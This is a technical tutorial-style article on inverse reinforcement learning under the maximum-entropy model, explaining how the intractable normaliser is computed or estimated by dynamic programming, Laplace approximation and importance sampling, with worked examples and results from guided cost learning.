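# Inverse reinforcement learning with an intractable normaliser: contrastive and sampling-based estimators

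## The maximum-entropy model and why its normaliser is hard to compute

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer an objective from recorded behaviour. For example, a taxi firm may have thousands of GPS traces but no record of how its drivers weigh time against tolls or awkward turns. These methods use the traces to learn a function that scores routes, which a planner can then use to recommend new ones. Rudolf Kálmán first proposed the problem in 1964 under the name inverse optimal control, according to *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023). Researchers have since applied inverse reinforcement learning to robots, video games, healthcare and models of how people move.

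Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes reinforcement learning as a class of methods for sequential decision making. An agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action using a rule called its policy, and the environment responds with a new state. A designer supplies a reward function, and the algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from recorded behaviour.

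On a road network, a state is the stretch of road that a car is on, and an action is a turn at the next junction. A trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. For a language model, it is a prompt with its response. A demonstration is a trajectory produced by the person or system whose objective we want to infer. We represent that objective as a cost function c(τ), which is low for behaviour that the demonstrator favours. Some papers instead use a reward, which is the cost with its sign reversed.

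Many cost functions fit the same behaviour. For instance, if every route has zero cost, then every route is optimal, and any driver's choices fit. An assumption about how demonstrators choose removes some of this ambiguity, and the usual one comes from a paper on taxi drivers.

### The model

Real drivers miss turnings and take detours, so a model that expects perfect behaviour fails on real data. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave every trajectory some probability and made that probability fall as the cost rises:

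p(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(−c(τ′)) over all possible trajectories τ′

Two trajectories with the same cost are equally likely, and each extra unit of cost divides a trajectory's probability by e. The normaliser Z, also called the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to one. When trajectories vary continuously, the sum over trajectories becomes an integral.

The exponential form follows from the principle of maximum entropy. Many distributions over routes match the demonstrations' average values for a chosen set of features, such as miles of motorway or the number of left turns. The principle selects the one with the highest entropy, which adds no assumptions beyond those averages. For deterministic environments, that distribution has the form above, with a cost that is a weighted sum of the features.

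Ziebart and colleagues normalised over whole trajectories so that routes with equal reward would have equal probability. Suppose a driver can reach the destination by three such routes. At the first junction, one turn leads to a single route and the other leads to a fork with two. The maximum-entropy model gives each route probability one third. A model that normalises separately at each junction gives the single route 50% and the other two 25% each, although the driver has no reason to prefer the single route. Normalising over whole trajectories avoids this distortion, but it requires computing a sum over all possible trajectories.

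With four trajectories the sum is easy. Let A, B, C and D have costs 0, 1, 2 and 5.

| Trajectory | Cost c | exp(−c) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.000 | 0.662 |
| B | 1 | 0.368 | 0.244 |
| C | 2 | 0.135 | 0.090 |
| D | 5 | 0.007 | 0.004 |

The third column adds up to Z ≈ 1.510, and dividing each entry by Z gives the fourth.

### Fitting the cost

The costs in the table were simply there. In practice the cost function has parameters θ, for example the weights of a neural network, and the task is to find values that make the demonstrations likely. Taking the negative logarithm of the model gives −log p(τ) = c(τ) + log Z. Averaging over N demonstrations gives the loss to minimise:

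L(θ) = (1/N) Σ c(τᵢ) + log Z

The first term is the mean cost of the demonstrations. The second depends on θ too, because Z contains the cost of every trajectory. Its gradient takes two steps:

∇ log Z = (1/Z) Σ ∇ exp(−c(τ)) = −Σ [exp(−c(τ))/Z] ∇c(τ)

The bracket is the model's own probability p(τ), so the sum is an average under the model. The full gradient is therefore

∇L = (mean of ∇c over the demonstrations) − (mean of ∇c over trajectories from the model)

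A step against this gradient lowers the cost of the demonstrated trajectories and raises the cost of trajectories that are likely under the current model. The parameters stop changing when the two averages are equal.

Suppose ten demonstrations consist of seven A's, two B's and one C, and each trajectory's cost is a free parameter. The mean demonstration cost is 0.4 and log Z is about 0.412, so the loss is 0.812. The gradient for each cost is the observed frequency minus the model's probability: +0.038 for A, −0.044 for B, +0.010 for C and −0.004 for D. Gradient descent therefore slightly lowers the costs of A and C and slightly raises those of B and D. Because D never occurs in the data, its gradient stays negative and its cost grows without bound. Cost functions that share parameters across trajectories usually limit this growth, since changing D's cost also changes the costs of other trajectories.

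Omitting log Z from the loss to avoid computing it leaves only the mean demonstration cost, and the simplest way to reduce that is to lower every cost. Subtracting 100 from all four costs lowers this truncated loss by 100 without changing how the trajectories rank, and the subtraction can be repeated without limit. With log Z included, the same subtraction adds exactly 100 to log Z, so the loss doesn't change.

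For a cost that is linear in its features and an environment without randomness, the loss is convex, so gradient methods can find its minimum. At the minimum, the model's average features match those of the demonstrations. If the true cost is linear in the same features, the model's behaviour also scores as well on it as the demonstrator's, even if the learned weights differ from the true ones. With a neural-network cost, the loss is no longer convex and the original feature-matching argument no longer applies, though Gleave and Toyer (2022) note in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the approach still appears to work well in practice.

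The first average in the gradient needs only the data. The second is over all possible trajectories and depends on θ, so training must recompute it at every step.

### When dynamic programming gives Z exactly

Four actions at each of 20 steps make 4²⁰ action sequences, about 1.1 trillion, which is far too many to list in a training loop. But many of those sequences pass through the same states, so if the cost of a trajectory is the sum of the costs of its steps, computations for the shared states can be reused.

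The four-trajectory example shows the mechanism. Let each trajectory consist of two choices between left and right. Going left first costs 0 and going right first costs 2. After left, the second choice costs 0 or 1; after right, it costs 0 or 3. The totals are 0, 1, 2 and 5, as before. Now work backwards:

- From the left-hand state, the remaining sum is exp(0) + exp(−1) ≈ 1.368.
- From the right-hand state, it is exp(0) + exp(−3) ≈ 1.050.
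- From the start, it is exp(0) × 1.368 + exp(−2) × 1.050 ≈ 1.510, which is Z.

The same numbers give the policy. It moves left first with probability 1.368/1.510 ≈ 0.906, then left again with probability 1/1.368 ≈ 0.731. The product of these is 0.662, the probability of A.

The backward pass saves nothing with only four trajectories. It saves work when different histories reach the same state, because the remaining sum from that state needs computing only once per time step. On a grid of 100 squares with four moves and 20 steps, the backward pass takes 100 × 4 × 20 = 8,000 small updates instead of a sum over 1.1 trillion terms.

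Ziebart and colleagues used a backward pass of this kind, followed by a forward pass that computes the expected number of visits to each state under the model, which is all the second half of the gradient requires. They applied the method to the road network around Pittsburgh, with over 300,000 road segments as states, and to GPS data from 25 taxi drivers. On 7,403 held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72.4% for a model that predicts the fastest route. Even with this method, they normalised only over a fixed class of reasonably good paths, for speed and to limit loops in the road network.

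Loops can also make Z infinite. Suppose a driver's path can be any length and each step offers two continuations, each with a cost of 0.5. The total weight of paths of length n then grows like (2 × exp(−0.5))ⁿ, or about 1.21ⁿ, so the sum over all lengths diverges even though every step has a positive cost. A limit on path length avoids this.

In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) later found that the published passes compute the expected visits only approximately, which Ziebart confirmed to them. Their exact algorithm combines a forward sum for the part of each path before a given step with a backward sum for the part after it. Its running time grows linearly with the number of actions and quadratically with both the number of states and the length of the longest demonstration. Padding shorter trajectories with a dummy state makes the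 growth with length linear. In their experiments, exact gradients recovered rewards better than approximate ones, so poor results from older implementations may be partly due to the approximation.

Gleave and Toyer describe the backward pass as soft value iteration. Ordinary value iteration gives each state the value of its best action, and the soft version replaces that maximum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials over actions. With deterministic transitions and a fixed starting state, Z is the exponential of the starting state's soft value, so computing it is as hard as solving a whole planning problem.

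One extension of the model to random environments multiplies exp(−c(τ)) by the probability of the state transitions in τ. Ziebart and colleagues derived it by assuming that the randomness has little effect on behaviour. Snoswell and colleagues gave a proper derivation, which shows that the extended model is the distribution closest to the environment's dynamics, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, among those that match the demonstrated features.

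Gleave and Toyer object that the maximum-entropy model describes a demonstrator who can ensure a lucky outcome by accepting an extra cost. For example, a shortcut might reach the goal half the time and end in disaster the other half. The model only halves the weight of the successful trajectory, which is equivalent to adding log 2 ≈ 0.69 to its cost, and it gives the disastrous one almost no weight. If the safe route costs over 0.69 more than the successful shortcut, the model prefers the shortcut. No policy could produce this distribution, because the demonstrator can't choose whether the shortcut succeeds. The derivation by Snoswell and colleagues doesn't answer the objection, because it shows which distribution solves the matching problem but not whether any agent could produce it. Ziebart's later variant, maximum *causal* entropy, avoids the fault by conditioning each choice only on what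 the agent knows at the time. The two models coincide when transitions are deterministic.

### What defeats it

The first difficulty is the size of the state space. The Google Maps study used a road graph of 200 million states, whose features would not fit into fast memory even for a single gradient step, so the study split the world into regions and trained a separate cost for each. The standard recursion also needs at least as many steps as the longest shortest path in the graph, because information about a destination spreads outwards one junction at a time. Starting the recursion from the lowest-cost route to the destination reduced that number. The final method runs the soft recursion for a limited number of steps and then follows the single lowest-cost route.

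Shortening the calculation loses little accuracy, if any. On a set of test cities, the shortened method matched a driver's exact route on 50.3% of trips, against 50.1% for the full maximum-entropy calculation with the same form of cost function. Worldwide, it matched 49.6%, against 42.8% for a hand-designed cost function of travel time plus penalties. But the shortened method needs a known map and fast shortest-path search, and most problems have neither.

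The normaliser is even harder to compute when states are continuous. A simulated robot arm has an angle and a velocity for each link, so two links make four dimensions. Dividing each dimension into 50 cells gives 6.25 million states for two links and about 15.6 billion for three. Levine and Koltun (2012) found in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* that grid-based maximum-entropy learning became intractable beyond two links. *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2019) avoids the grid by integrating over control sequences directly, which is possible because known dynamics determine the states once the controls are fixed. The integral then has one dimension for every control at every time step. *Diversity in Action* (2020), which studies the inverse problem with several interacting agents, calls the derivation of Z "the most daunting task" in such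 settings.

Dynamic programming also fails on text, but for a different reason. The state of a language model is everything written so far, so once two responses differ in one word, they never reach the same state again, and dynamic programming can't reuse work between them from that point on. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens.

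Lastly, the backward pass requires a table of where each action leads from each state. No such table exists for a physical robot or a simulator that can only run forwards. Trajectories can still be collected by acting in the environment, so methods for these cases rely on samples.

### The Laplace approximation

Levine and Koltun avoided the global sum by looking only at the neighbourhood of each demonstration. Write u for the vector of all actions in a demonstration, d for its number of entries, g for the gradient of the total cost at u, and H for the matrix of second derivatives there. Near u, a second-order Taylor expansion turns the cost into a quadratic bowl. The integral of exp(−cost) over a quadratic bowl is a Gaussian integral with a known answer, so

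log p(u) ≈ −½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log det H − (d/2) log 2π

The level of the cost at the demonstration cancels, leaving only its slope and curvature. The first term penalises slope, because a demonstration should lie near a local minimum of the cost. The second favours high curvature, where small departures from the demonstration raise the cost sharply. Direct evaluation takes time cubic in the length of the path, or linear if the dynamics are also linearised.

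The approximation assumes that the demonstrator's trajectory is locally optimal, meaning that no small change to the actions would improve it. Levine and Koltun treat this as an advantage, since a driver may take every corner well and still choose a poor route. In a navigation test where the demonstrations were only locally optimal, their method recovered a cost that led to the correct policy, but grid-based maximum-entropy learning did not, even with more examples. They also fitted costs to human driving in a simulator. For an aggressive style, the average speed was 158.1 km/h under the learned cost and 158.2 km/h for the human. The match was looser for a tailgating style, with 97.5 km/h under the learned cost and 115.3 km/h for the human.

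The method also needs deterministic dynamics, a fixed number of steps, and features that are differentiable in states and actions. H must have a positive determinant, but this fails when a demonstration lies on a ridge, so Levine and Koltun added an artificial curvature term and gradually removed it during training. The approximation leaves out distant alternatives. If the cost has two equally deep and wide valleys far apart, the estimate of Z includes only one and is half the true value. A local method therefore discards evidence about the cost when a demonstrator has compared distant options and rejected them.

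Two approaches remain for problems with discrete choices, unknown dynamics or many separate good solutions. The first estimates Z from sampled trajectories, weighted to correct for the distribution they were drawn from. The second replaces the likelihood with a different loss, in which Z either cancels or is fitted as an extra parameter.

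## Importance sampling from a fixed proposal

To estimate Z from samples, choose a distribution q over trajectories that is easy to sample from, and multiply and divide each term of the sum by q:

Z = Σ exp(−c(τ)) = Σ q(τ) · [exp(−c(τ))/q(τ)]

The distribution q is the proposal distribution, and the bracket is the importance weight w(τ). The right-hand side is the average weight of a trajectory from q, so M sampled trajectories give the estimate

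Ẑ = (1/M) Σ w(τⱼ)

Dividing by q corrects for how often the proposal produces each trajectory. If the proposal produces trajectory A twice as often as trajectory B, the division halves the weight of each sample of A relative to each sample of B. Some methods drop the 1/q weights, so their average no longer estimates Z.

The estimate is unbiased for any M, meaning its expected value is Z, but only if q can produce every possible trajectory. In the four-trajectory example, if the proposal never produces A, the estimate converges to 0.510 instead of 1.510 as we take more samples.

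Two proposals for that example will show what can go wrong. The uniform one gives each trajectory probability 0.25. The skewed one gives A, B and C probability 0.1 each and D 0.7.

| Trajectory | exp(−c) | Weight, uniform proposal | Weight, skewed proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.000 | 4.000 | 10.000 |
| B | 0.368 | 1.472 | 3.679 |
| C | 0.135 | 0.541 | 1.353 |
| D | 0.007 | 0.027 | 0.010 |

### Why the dynamics can stay unknown

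For a robot, the usual proposal is a policy that runs in the real environment. The probability of a recorded trajectory is then q(τ) = D(τ)π(τ), where D(τ) is the probability of the starting state and the state transitions, and π(τ) is the product of the policy's action probabilities. We know π(τ) but usually not D(τ).

The extended model for random environments contains the same factor, since it sets p(τ) proportional to D(τ)exp(−c(τ)). Its weights are therefore

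w(τ) = D(τ)exp(−c(τ)) / [D(τ)π(τ)] = exp(−c(τ))/π(τ)

and D cancels. The cancellation requires that the samples come from the same environment as the demonstrations and that the model includes the dynamics. If the model leaves them out, the weight keeps a factor 1/D(τ) that nobody can compute. In a random environment the convenience therefore has a price, because the extended model is the one that Gleave and Toyer criticised for treating good luck as something a demonstrator can choose.

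This problem does not arise for language models, because each new state is the old text plus one token. The transitions therefore have probability one, and π(τ) is a product of token probabilities that the model already computes.

### The self-normalised gradient

Replacing log Z by log Ẑ in the loss and differentiating gives

∇L ≈ (mean of ∇c over the demonstrations) − Σ w̃ⱼ ∇c(τⱼ), where w̃ⱼ = wⱼ / Σ wₖ

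The shares w̃ⱼ add up to one, and each sample counts in proportion to its weight. A constant factor in q cancels from the shares, so an unnormalised q gives the same gradient.

Suppose ten samples from the skewed proposal match its probabilities exactly, with one A, one B, one C and seven D's. The shares of the total weight are 0.662 for A, 0.244 for B, 0.090 for C and 0.004 for the D's together. These equal the model's true probabilities, but a single trajectory supplies two thirds of the weight. If the sample had contained an eighth D instead of the A, B's share would have been 0.72.

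### Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this kind of gradient to learn rewards without a model of the environment. They start from a baseline policy and look for the smallest change to its behaviour that explains the demonstrations. Write Q for the distribution over fixed-length trajectories that the baseline policy produces. The method then has four steps:

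1. Compute the average f̂ᵢ of each feature over the demonstrations.
2. Consider all trajectory distributions P whose average features lie within a tolerance εᵢ of f̂ᵢ, and look for the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from Q (the average of log P/Q under P, also called relative entropy). Hoeffding's inequality sets the tolerances, which allow for the error in averaging over few demonstrations.
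3. Solve this problem with Lagrange multipliers θᵢ. The solution is P(τ) = Q(τ)exp(Σ θᵢfᵢ(τ))/Z(θ), so the multipliers are reward weights and the cost is −Σ θᵢfᵢ(τ). Finding them means maximising Σ θᵢf̂ᵢ − log Z(θ) − Σ |θᵢ|εᵢ, which is concave.
4. Estimate the gradient from trajectories of any policy π, giving each the weight exp(Σ θᵢfᵢ(τ))U(τ)/π(τ), where U(τ) is the probability of its actions under the baseline policy. The unknown dynamics cancel.

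If the baseline policy chooses uniformly and every state offers the same number of actions, U is constant and P is the extended maximum-entropy model. The tolerances add a penalty on large reward weights. The demonstrator doesn't have to be optimal.

Boularias and colleagues compared the method with three others. The first was maximum-entropy learning with a transition model estimated from samples. The second was a version of maximum margin planning, which looks for a reward under which the demonstrations beat the alternatives by a margin. The third copied the expert's action from the nearest demonstrated states. In the two small simulated problems, they scored each learned reward by planning with the true dynamics, so a poor planner couldn't distort the comparison.

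With ten demonstrations on a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states, relative entropy IRL and model-based maximum entropy IRL both recovered a reward close to the true one and learned almost optimal driving policies. But the model-based method was given a list of the possible next states and only had to learn how often actions succeed. Copying the actions demonstrated in nearby states took about 100 demonstrations to reach an optimal policy.

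The two methods performed differently on a 50 × 50 grid where actions succeeded 70% of the time and each trajectory started from a random square. The estimated transition model was poor, and the model-based method never learned that the goal was valuable, so its average reward was zero. Relative entropy learning recovered a reward similar to the true one from ten demonstrations and only ten uniformly sampled trajectories.

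The last test used 17 recorded human movements in ball-in-a-cup, a game where the player swings a ball on a string into a cup. Ten served as demonstrations. With 290 features, the learned reward led to a 100% success rate after 1,000 sampled trajectories, averaged over three runs. However, one feature recorded whether the ball was in the cup, and the policy search started from the other seven human movements, altered slightly so that they missed. So the result doesn't show that a policy could learn the movement from scratch with this reward.

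All three tests used a cost that is linear in hand-designed features, and on the racetrack these included the finish line and driving off the track, which are exactly what the true reward depends on. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) instead ran relative entropy learning on a real robot with a neural-network cost. The robot succeeded in placing a dish in a rack 0% of the time, and when it poured almonds from one cup to another, only 10% ended up in the target cup. In the paper's simulated tasks, more samples generally didn't help, because they all came from the same distribution.

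### The bias of log Z

The loss contains log Z, and an unbiased estimate of Z doesn't give an unbiased estimate of its logarithm. If Ẑ is 50% too high, its logarithm is 0.41 too high, but if Ẑ is 50% too low, its logarithm is 0.69 too low. Errors of equal size therefore don't cancel. A second-order expansion shows how much remains:

log Ẑ ≈ log Z + (Ẑ − Z)/Z − (Ẑ − Z)²/(2Z²)

The middle term averages to zero because Ẑ is unbiased, and the average of (Ẑ − Z)² is Var(w)/M. On average, then, log Ẑ is too low by about

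Var(w) / (2MZ²)

The relative variance of the weights, Var(w)/Z², is about 1.02 for the uniform proposal and 4.06 for the skewed one. With M = 10, the formula gives a bias of 0.05 for the uniform proposal, which is close to the exact value, and 0.20 for the skewed one.

For the skewed proposal, the formula underestimates the bias, which is about 0.35 when averaged over every possible set of ten samples. All ten samples are D with probability 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03, and log Z is then estimated at −4.64 instead of 0.41. This outcome alone contributes 0.14 to the bias.

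The random error in log Ẑ is larger than the bias. Its typical size is √(relative variance/M), or about 0.32 for the uniform proposal with ten samples. Merhav (2026), in *Grouped Reverse Importance Sampling for the Partition Function*, derives the same relation for a related method that samples from the target and reweights towards a simpler distribution. If each gradient step uses fresh samples, the random errors average out over many steps, but the bias remains and changes with θ. Gradient descent on the sampled loss therefore moves partly towards costs that make the weights more uneven, since these lower log Ẑ without improving the fit.

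Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, bound the same bias for language-model training. They train a model towards a target distribution proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), where π_ref is a fixed reference model, r is a verifier's score for response y, and β controls how strongly the score counts. Each prompt has its own normaliser, which they estimate from K responses of the reference model (24 in their main runs) and then freeze. The proposal is the reference model itself, so the weights are exp(r/β). If no weight is below a positive number a, then

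0 ≤ log Z − E[log Ẑ] ≤ Var(w)/(2Ka²)

Their scores are never negative, so they can take a = 1. The bound has the same form as the approximation above, but with the smallest possible weight in place of Z, so it is useful only when the weights vary little. For the uniform proposal in the four-trajectory example, the smallest weight is 0.027 and the bound is about 160, while the actual bias is about 0.05.

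### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative as the weighted ones. The usual estimate is

ESS = (Σ wⱼ)² / Σ wⱼ²

The effective sample size equals the number of samples, M, when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. For large M, it is about M divided by one plus the relative variance of the weights. Ten samples therefore give an effective sample size of about 4.9 under the uniform proposal and 2.0 under the skewed one.

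A low effective sample size is a clear warning, but a high one can mislead. When all ten samples from the skewed proposal are D, the weights are equal and the effective sample size is 10, the maximum, although log Ẑ is wrong by 5. The formula uses only the sampled weights, so it doesn't account for important trajectories that were never sampled. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, similarly warn about judging convergence by the variance of the sampled weights.

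Long trajectories make the weights more uneven because a trajectory's weight is a product over its steps. Suppose a driver makes ten independent choices, each among four options with the same costs as A to D. One plus the relative variance is then raised to the tenth power. The uniform proposal needs about 2.02¹⁰ ≈ 1,150 samples for each effective sample, and the skewed proposal needs about 5.06¹⁰, or 11 million. Shkurti, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning (Part II)*, also warns that a single weight may outweigh all the rest when samples are high-dimensional.

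The required number of samples doesn't always grow exponentially. Chatterjee and Diaconis analyse paths that cross an n × n grid by moving only up or right. The target gives all such paths equal probability, and the proposal tosses a fair coin at each step until the path reaches the top or right edge, after which its route is forced. The required number of samples grows only like √n because the proposal and the target differ mainly in where the path meets the edge, whereas a mismatch at every step makes the growth exponential.

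### How many samples are needed

Chatterjee and Diaconis relate the required sample size to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between target and proposal. Let ρ(τ) = p(τ)/q(τ), and let L be the average of log ρ over trajectories from the target p. Their main result is that about exp(L) samples are both necessary and sufficient, provided that log ρ stays close to its average. In terms of Z, a sample of size exp(L + t) with t ≥ 0 satisfies

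E|Ẑ/Z − 1| ≤ exp(−t/4) + 2√P(log ρ > L + t/2)

where the probability is under the target. With only exp(L − t) samples, for any δ between 0 and 1,

P(Ẑ/Z ≥ 1 − δ) ≤ exp(−t/2) + P(log ρ ≤ L − t/2)/(1 − δ)

When log ρ stays close to L, the second bound shows that too small a sample is very likely to underestimate Z. The bounds show roughly where the threshold is but are too loose for choosing a sample size. For exp(−t/4) to fall to 0.1, t must be 9.2, which multiplies the sample size by about 10,000.

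For the ten-choice driver, L is 5.3 under the uniform proposal, so exp(L) is about 200. Under the skewed proposal, exp(L) is about 1.7 million. The figure of 200 is well below the 1,150 from the relative variance, which gives extra influence to rare, very large weights. In general, exp(L) is at most one plus the relative variance, and *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) includes a case where L is finite but the variance is infinite. But the threshold isn't sharp for trajectories this short. With the uniform proposal, log ρ typically varies by about 2.3 either side of its average, which corresponds to a factor of about ten in sample size.

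For text, exp(L) can be large even when the log ratio per token is small. If the log ratio averages 0.02 per token, a 500-token response has L = 10, and exp(L) is about 22,000 samples for a single prompt.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replace the threshold with an exact condition. They consider a sequence of problems, such as ever longer trajectories, with a sample size M for each. Applied to Z, their theorem shows that Ẑ/Z converges to 1 if and only if ρ(τ)/M converges to zero in distribution for τ drawn from the target. M must therefore grow faster than the density ratio of nearly every trajectory from the target. The average log ratio alone doesn't guarantee this.

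Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, ask what a limit on the divergence guarantees without any assumption that log ρ stays close to its average. An f-divergence is the average of f(ρ) under the proposal, for a convex, non-negative function f with f(1) = f′(1) = 0. Different choices of f give the Kullback–Leibler divergence or the relative variance. Their upper bound requires f(t)/t² to be decreasing for t ≥ c, for some constant c ≥ 1. Up to a constant factor, Z can then be estimated to within a factor of 1 ± ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from a sample whose size is the larger of

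γ(6D/ε) · log(1/δ)/ε and c²/ε²

where D is the f-divergence of the target from the proposal and γ(x) is the smallest t ≥ 1 with f(t)/t ≥ x. The estimator in this theorem isn't the plain average: it splits the samples into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages.

If D is the relative variance, the required sample size is of order D/ε², as in the textbook calculation. If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it is of order exp(kD/ε)/ε for some constant k, which is far larger than the exp(D) of Chatterjee and Diaconis. The results are compatible because Chatterjee and Diaconis require log ρ to stay near its average, which excludes some difficult targets. For example, a target can have a tenth of its probability where ρ is about exp(10) ≈ 22,000. That region adds only 0.1 × 10 = 1 to the divergence, but a sample that misses it underestimates Z by 10%. Block and Shetty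 also prove matching lower bounds for the worst case, so no other estimator can avoid this growth for every target.

In *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, Sanz-Alonso (2016) found that total variation and Hellinger distance give weaker necessary conditions on sample size than the Kullback–Leibler divergence or the relative variance. Block and Shetty show that bounding either distance can't guarantee an accurate estimate from any finite number of samples, since the target may still have probability where the proposal has none.

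Estimating the gradient places slightly stronger requirements on the proposal than estimating Z does. The gradient estimate is a ratio of two estimates, and Block and Shetty's guarantee for self-normalised averages of a bounded, positive function requires the proposal to cover both the target and the target reweighted by that function.

### When the sampled loss has no minimum

The exact loss has a floor because lowering the cost of a demonstration also raises log Z. The sampled loss can lose this floor. Take the ten demonstrations from before, seven A's, two B's and one C, and suppose that all ten samples are D. The sampled loss is

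0.7c(A) + 0.2c(B) + 0.1c(C) − c(D) − log 0.7

No term in this expression penalises lowering the costs of A, B and C or raising the cost of D. At the original costs, the sampled loss is −4.24, while the true loss is 0.81. Lowering the cost of each of the three demonstrated trajectories by 100 reduces the sampled loss to −104.24 but hardly changes the true loss.

If each trajectory has its own cost, the sampled loss has no minimum when even one demonstrated trajectory is missing from the samples, because that trajectory's cost can decrease without limit. With ten samples, the probability of missing at least one of A, B and C is about 17% under the uniform proposal and 75% under the skewed one. In a continuous space, samples almost never coincide with a demonstration, so a sufficiently flexible neural network can assign a very low cost to a narrow region around each demonstration without changing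 the sampled costs.

A cost that is linear in a few features is less likely to give an unbounded sampled loss. Without a penalty, the loss is bounded exactly when some weighted average of the samples' features equals the average features of the demonstrations. Relative entropy learning relaxes this condition by requiring the averages to agree only to within tolerances εᵢ. Even random driving can meet the condition on a racetrack with three features, but the condition can fail in many more directions when the cost is a network with thousands of parameters.

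When Finn and colleagues trained on small batches, the loss often became unbounded, so they added the demonstrations in each batch to the samples for estimating Z. This bounds the loss from below again. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the demonstrations' own terms raise log Ẑ by at least as much as their mean cost falls, apart from a constant that depends only on the proposal densities. Weighting the demonstrations also requires their density, which is unknown, so Finn and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the demonstrated trajectories and used its density instead. In a simulated test where the true density was available, the divergence between the learned and true trajectory distributions, summed over 100 time steps, was 273 with the Gaussian estimate and 231 with the true density.

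## Proposals that adapt to the learned cost

The ideal proposal is the model distribution itself. If q(τ) = exp(−c(τ))/Z, every trajectory has the same weight:

w(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / q(τ) = Z

A single sample then gives Z exactly, but computing this q requires Z. The ideal proposal also changes with every update of the cost, so a fixed one can't stay ideal during training.

A policy can approach the ideal without anyone computing Z. Let q be the distribution of the policy's trajectories, and score the policy by its expected cost minus its entropy:

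F(q) = E_q[c(τ)] + E_q[log q(τ)] = KL(q‖p) − log Z

KL(q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from the model p. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so F reaches its minimum, −log Z, when the policy samples from the model. Minimising F is a reinforcement learning problem with a bonus for randomness. Gleave and Toyer point out that solving it fully after every cost update would take an extremely large amount of computation.

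With importance weights, an approximate solution is good enough. Suppose a short policy search in the four-trajectory example gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. These differ from the model's 0.662, 0.244, 0.090 and 0.004, but the relative variance of the weights is only 0.13, compared with 1.02 for the uniform proposal. Ten samples therefore have an effective sample size of about 8.9 instead of 4.9.

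Adaptive methods alternate between fitting the cost and improving the policy. According to Gleave and Toyer, a few steps of reinforcement learning after each cost update can be enough. *rePIRL* (2026) uses the same alternation to learn rewards for the reasoning of language models. It states that the importance weights approach 1 as the policy improves, which is true of weights already divided by the normaliser Z.

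### Guided cost learning

Finn and colleagues built this alternation into guided cost learning, which works as follows:

1. Start with a random policy or one fitted to the demonstrations.
2. Run the current policy and record a few trajectories. In the simulated tests, each round used five.
3. Add them to a pool of all the trajectories recorded so far.
4. Refit the cost. Each gradient step takes a small batch of demonstrations and a small batch from the pool, adds the demonstrations to the pool batch, and computes the self-normalised gradient.
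5. Improve the policy under the new cost, using only the latest trajectories.
6. Return to step 2. After the last round, keep both the cost and the policy.

Many earlier methods solved a complete control problem inside every cost update. Guided cost learning instead updates the cost inside the policy search. The policy search already needs trajectories from the robot, so the cost update requires no extra ones.

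The policy in step 5 is a linear-Gaussian controller, whose action at each time step is a linear function of the state plus Gaussian noise. Because the dynamics are unknown, the method fits a separate linear dynamics model for each time step. It then improves the controller using a version of the linear-quadratic regulator, the standard solution for linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

A limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old trajectory distributions keeps each policy update small. The linear models are accurate only near the recorded trajectories, and in the early rounds a large update would also fit the policy to a cost that is still poor. The limit depends on how closely the predicted improvement matches the actual one. Because the cost changes between rounds, Finn and colleagues measured both improvements with the previous cost.

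The entropy term prevents the policy from always producing the lowest-cost trajectory. In the four-trajectory example, a policy without it would eventually produce only A. Every weight would then be 1, and the estimate of Z would be 1.000 instead of 1.510. Ten such samples would have an effective sample size of 10, so checking the effective sample size would not reveal the error.

### Weights for a mixed pool

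The pool contains trajectories from many past policies. Finn and colleagues divide by the average density of all k policies, whichever one produced the sample:

w(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / [(1/k) Σ qᵢ(τ)]

Suppose half the samples come from the uniform proposal and half from the skewed one. If each sample's weight used only the density of its own proposal, an A from the skewed proposal would have weight 10. Mixture weights use the average density of the two proposals, which is 0.175 for A, so every A has weight 5.7. This reduces the relative variance from about 2.5 to 1.7. Mixture weights also require only one of the policies to cover each trajectory, whereas separate weights require all of them to.

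The single Gaussian used to estimate the density of the demonstrations can fit poorly when they fall into separate groups. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the mean path goes through the obstacle. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) suggests using the current model's density for the demonstrations instead, which makes the method equivalent to a form of adversarial training.

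### The two regularisers

Better samples don't remove the ambiguity of a neural-network cost, so Finn and colleagues added two penalties. The first penalises changes in the slope of the cost along a trajectory:

Σ [(c(xₜ₊₁) − c(xₜ)) − (c(xₜ) − c(xₜ₋₁))]²

Costs of 5, 4, 3 and 2 at successive states have a penalty of zero, while costs of 5, 1, 4 and 2 have a penalty of 74. A smooth cost is easier for a policy search to follow.

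The second penalty applies only to demonstrations and encourages their cost to fall steadily towards the end:

Σ [max(0, c(xₜ) − c(xₜ₋₁) − 1)]²

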